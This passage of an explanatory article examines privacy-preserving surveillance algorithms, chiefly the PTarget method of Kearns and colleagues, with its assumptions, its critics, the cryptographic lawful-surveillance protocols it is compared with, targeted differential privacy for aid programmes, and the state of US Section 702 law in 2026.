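Moving from Lap(20) to Lap(40) means investigating about 16,000 more innocent people. The lower multiplier applies to every protected person, but it matters mainly to the few who, like Betty, link two groups of targets.

The supplement describes the extreme case, in which an agency investigates everybody and so doesn't need the network. Informational privacy is then perfect (ε = 0), but intrusion is as great as it can be. Judged by ε alone, no search would rank above surveillance of the whole population.

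Kearns and his co-authors reject that option because of its cost and because subjecting everyone to background checks "may not be defensible". The second reason is a moral limit on intrusion, but the privacy definition does not include it. In the model, only the investigation budget limits the agency, and an agency with more money or cheaper methods could raise that budget without weakening the privacy guarantee.

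In its first phase, which adds no noise, PTarget investigates every contact of each confirmed target, so a target with 300 contacts can lead to 300 investigations, even if all of those contacts are innocent. Kearns acknowledged to Pacific Standard that the method does not stop innocent people from being investigated.

### Secret, infallible investigations

The guarantee depends on nobody noticing the investigations. Kearns and colleagues consider this realistic when an agency intercepts emails and calls, or tests blood samples it already has. They say their model does not fit investigations in which officials interview a person's family, friends and colleagues. In phase one the agency examines exactly the people in touch with a known target, so a neighbour who saw investigators at Betty's door could guess that she knew a target. Much contact tracing has the same problem, because health workers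 have to approach people to test them.

In the model, investigations also never make mistakes. If a real investigation wrongly identified an innocent person as a target, that person would lose all protection. The theorem could still hold, but it would protect the people an investigation would clear, rather than the people who are innocent. Such mistakes would matter most when targets are rare. With a false positive rate of 1%, an agency that had to clear 2,400 innocent people before reaching the next target would almost certainly mistake one of them for a target first. It would then put that person on the list of targets and investigate all of their contacts.

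Finally, the model treats each person's status as fixed, regardless of their contacts. This assumption fits diseases poorly, because they spread through contacts. Suppose Betty caught an infection from Charles, passed it to Alice and then recovered. Without Betty's contacts, Alice would be healthy. But the definition compares the real network with one in which Betty lacks those contacts and Alice is still infected, so it ignores what Alice's infection reveals about Betty. Anyone who knows that Betty is the only link between Alice and Charles can guess that she carried the disease.

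### When private data define the target

The paper leaves open whether protected people can have a rigorous guarantee when private data determine who is a target. For instance, an agency might define a target as anyone who has called three known members of a group. Changing Betty's contacts could then turn her into a target. Protected differential privacy does not cover such a change, because it compares only networks in which everyone's status is the same.

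One-sided differential privacy, which Doudalis and colleagues proposed in 2017, offers a partial answer. A policy labels each record as sensitive or not by its contents. The guarantee covers only sensitive records, but it compares each of them with every possible replacement, including non-sensitive ones. It therefore hides whether a record is sensitive as well as what it contains.

This extra secrecy would be expensive in a search. Suppose that an agency never names a protected person, so Betty stays off the list with probability 1. If different data would have made her a target, the guarantee requires

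1 ≤ e^ε × Pr[she stays off the list as a target].

If she is a target, the agency must therefore miss her with probability at least e^(−ε). It can find her at most 63% of the time at ε = 1, and at most 9.5% at ε = 0.1. Doudalis and his co-authors give an algorithm that reaches this limit by releasing each non-sensitive record with probability 1 − e^(−ε).

Their result does not fully apply to a contact network. Their proof that an attacker learns little about whether a record is sensitive assumes that the attacker knows of no correlation between that record and the rest of the data. In a network, every contact appears in two people's records, so those records are correlated.

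### The critics

Lee Tien, a senior attorney at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that collecting the network and investigating people are both intrusive. "That's a lot of intrusion," he told Pacific Standard. The best reply is that the paper admits this and tries only to reduce a further harm, given that the agency already has the data. That reply works only as long as the agency has the data, and the National Research Council committee did not say that bulk collection must continue.

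Tien also argued that governments should have to justify their surveillance in public. The paper has no mechanism for this, but differential privacy is compatible with it because the guarantee holds even if everyone knows the algorithm and the amount of noise. A legislature could therefore make an agency publish both. An inspector with access to the agency's systems would still have to check that it followed the published method, since outsiders could not tell from a list of arrests.

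The inspector would also have to count the searches. When Schneier (2016) posted the paper's abstract on his security blog, in *Research on Balancing Privacy with Surveillance*, reader Max Shron pointed out that differential privacy requires more noise as people ask more questions. By the supplement's lemma, twelve searches of the same contacts, each finding three new components with Lap(20) noise, would have a total privacy loss of up to 3.6, which corresponds to a risk multiplier of about 37.

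Another of Schneier's readers asked who decides which people are targets, and whether it would be the FBI or the authorities in China or Saudi Arabia. Motherboard's *Algorithms Claim to Hunt Terrorists While Protecting the Privacy of Others* likewise called the idea of a divided population "ominous". This is arguably a political question that no algorithm could settle, and the Penn article concedes that the method does not address it, but how much the guarantee protects people depends on the answer. If a government declared all its critics targets, the theorem would still hold but would protect none of them. If it declared everyone a target, any search would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, because there would be no protected person whose contacts could change.

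Techdirt's *Algorithm Might Protect Non-Targets Caught In Surveillance* raised the practical objection that agencies have little reason to use the method. The technology site argued that investigators prefer the most direct route to a suspect, and that legal immunity often shields officials who violate people's rights. It described the algorithm partly as a system that warns investigators when an arrest might expose a bystander. PTarget gives no such warning, but the objection still applies. An agency would have to carry out extra investigations for the benefit of bystanders. It would also have to give up some familiar techniques, since the preprint by Kearns and colleagues says their framework deliberately excludes some common search algorithms. The Penn article says that agencies would have to adopt the method voluntarily.

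Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, answer a similar objection to their own work on cryptographic surveillance tools. They accept that agencies may not want such tools now, but argue that voters and courts could change this. Courts have already refused to admit some evidence from warrantless electronic searches, so agencies may come to want methods that independent experts have examined. This is a reason to continue the research, although it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

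Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a privacy researcher then at Harvard, was more favourable. He told Pacific Standard that the model was "very interesting" and a smart extension of differential privacy to social networks, but that it was theoretical and "not a complete solution". The authors agree, and describe the work as a proof of concept.

### Keeping the data from the agency

PTarget hides information from people who see what the agency does. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, try to hide it from the agency itself. In their design, phone companies keep the call records and several government agencies have to cooperate:

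1. The agencies agree on a warrant, which specifies a target's phone number and a maximum number of hops.
2. The company that serves this number encrypts it so that the agencies can read it only if they all cooperate. The company also returns the number's contacts, each encrypted for the company that serves that contact.
3. The agencies forward the encrypted contacts to those companies, which repeat the process until the search reaches the maximum number of hops.
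4. The agencies compare the resulting encrypted list with others, such as a list of phones that were near a crime, and decrypt only the numbers that appear on all of them.

The warrant also limits how well connected a go-between can be. If a target calls a popular pizza restaurant, the agencies do not collect data on everyone else who called it.

These restrictions matter because contact chaining quickly reaches many people. If each person has 30 contacts, a three-hop search reaches about 27,000 people. In a test on a Slovakian social network with 1.6 million users, a search of roughly that size took less than two minutes.

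The two designs protect Betty against different risks. Under the cryptographic protocol, the agencies would not learn her number unless it also appeared on the other lists. But if they then arrested Alice and Charles, the town could still infer that Betty was the link, because the protocol adds no noise to the outcome. PTarget weakens that inference but lets the agency see all of Betty's contacts.

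PTarget and the protocol of Segal and colleagues also require trust in different parties. The protocol fails if all the agencies collude, or if a phone company secretly helps one of them. PTarget relies on a single agency to add the noise and keep its investigations secret.

The two papers define "targeted" differently. Segal and his co-authors use it for people under suspicion whom a proper warrant covers. Kearns and colleagues use it for people who really are terrorists or infected, whether or not anyone suspects them. The warrant-based definition is closer to how legal rights usually work, since a court has to decide before anybody knows who is guilty.

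Feigenbaum and Ford mention the PNAS paper in one sentence, as closely related work, and do not evaluate it. But two worries they discuss about their own proposals also apply to it. One is that officials will exaggerate what the research shows. The PNAS article itself says that acting on its list of targets "will not compromise the privacy of the protected", and the Penn article promises "mathematical certainty". But the theorem only limits what the results reveal about people's contacts, and the limit loosens with every new component.

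Their other worry is that privacy tools could entrench data collection. Phone networks might one day route calls without creating revealing records, but agencies with a privacy-preserving way to use such records would find it easier to resist the change. Feigenbaum and Ford consider these concerns reasonable but think the research is still worthwhile, because governments will keep seeking the data and voters will keep asking them to catch criminals.

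### Targeting people for aid and loans

*Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (Kohli and Blumenstock, 2024) presents a method with a similar name but a quite different purpose. It is meant for programmes that use mobile phone data to decide who should receive aid or a loan. The phone company adds noise to the data before passing them on, which protects people's privacy from the organisation that makes the decision. Everyone gets the same guarantee, including the people the programme selects.

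Their definition weakens differential privacy in another way. Each person's data are a list of numbers, scaled so that any two people's lists are at most a distance of 2 apart. The usual inequality has to hold only when one person's data change by a distance of at most B. At B = 2 this is ordinary differential privacy. A smaller B hides the differences between similar people but lets the programme distinguish a poor person from a rich one. Eligibility here depends on private data, a case the PNAS paper left open.

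In a simulation of an aid programme in Togo, setting B to 0.25 wrongly excluded about 2,000 more poor people than the original data did. Ordinary differential privacy excluded about 115,000 more. For a lender in Nigeria, setting B to 0.1 reduced profits by 12%.

The formal protection for these results was weak. The tests used a total ε of 2.5 to 4, which corresponds to a risk multiplier of 12 to 55, even for changes smaller than B. In Togo at B = 0.25, protection against an attacker trying to tell likely data values from unlikely ones was only about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.84 under ordinary differential privacy.

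### US law in 2026

In 2019 the NSA shut down the call-records programme that followed the Snowden disclosures, and the programme's authority under the USA FREEDOM Act expired in March 2020.

The current dispute in Congress concerns a different power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and would not settle the rules for bulk domestic phone records. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including those with Americans. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reported on June 12, 2026 that the law was about to lapse, after President Trump's choice of intelligence chief complicated its renewal. It did lapse, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.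 Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics, who have long sought a warrant requirement, want major reforms first.

The NSA can protect Americans who turn up in Section 702 surveillance by replacing their names in its reports with phrases such as "a U.S. person". In its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted 4,043 reports in 2025 that referred to Americans or American organisations. Of these, 2,423 masked at least one identity and 2,000 named at least one openly. The NSA also revealed 24,487 masked identities to other agencies that asked for them, a high figure that ODNI attributes to a single report on foreign cyberattacks. Although masking limits which officials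 see a name, outsiders can still draw inferences when the government acts on the report, which is the problem that PTarget addresses.
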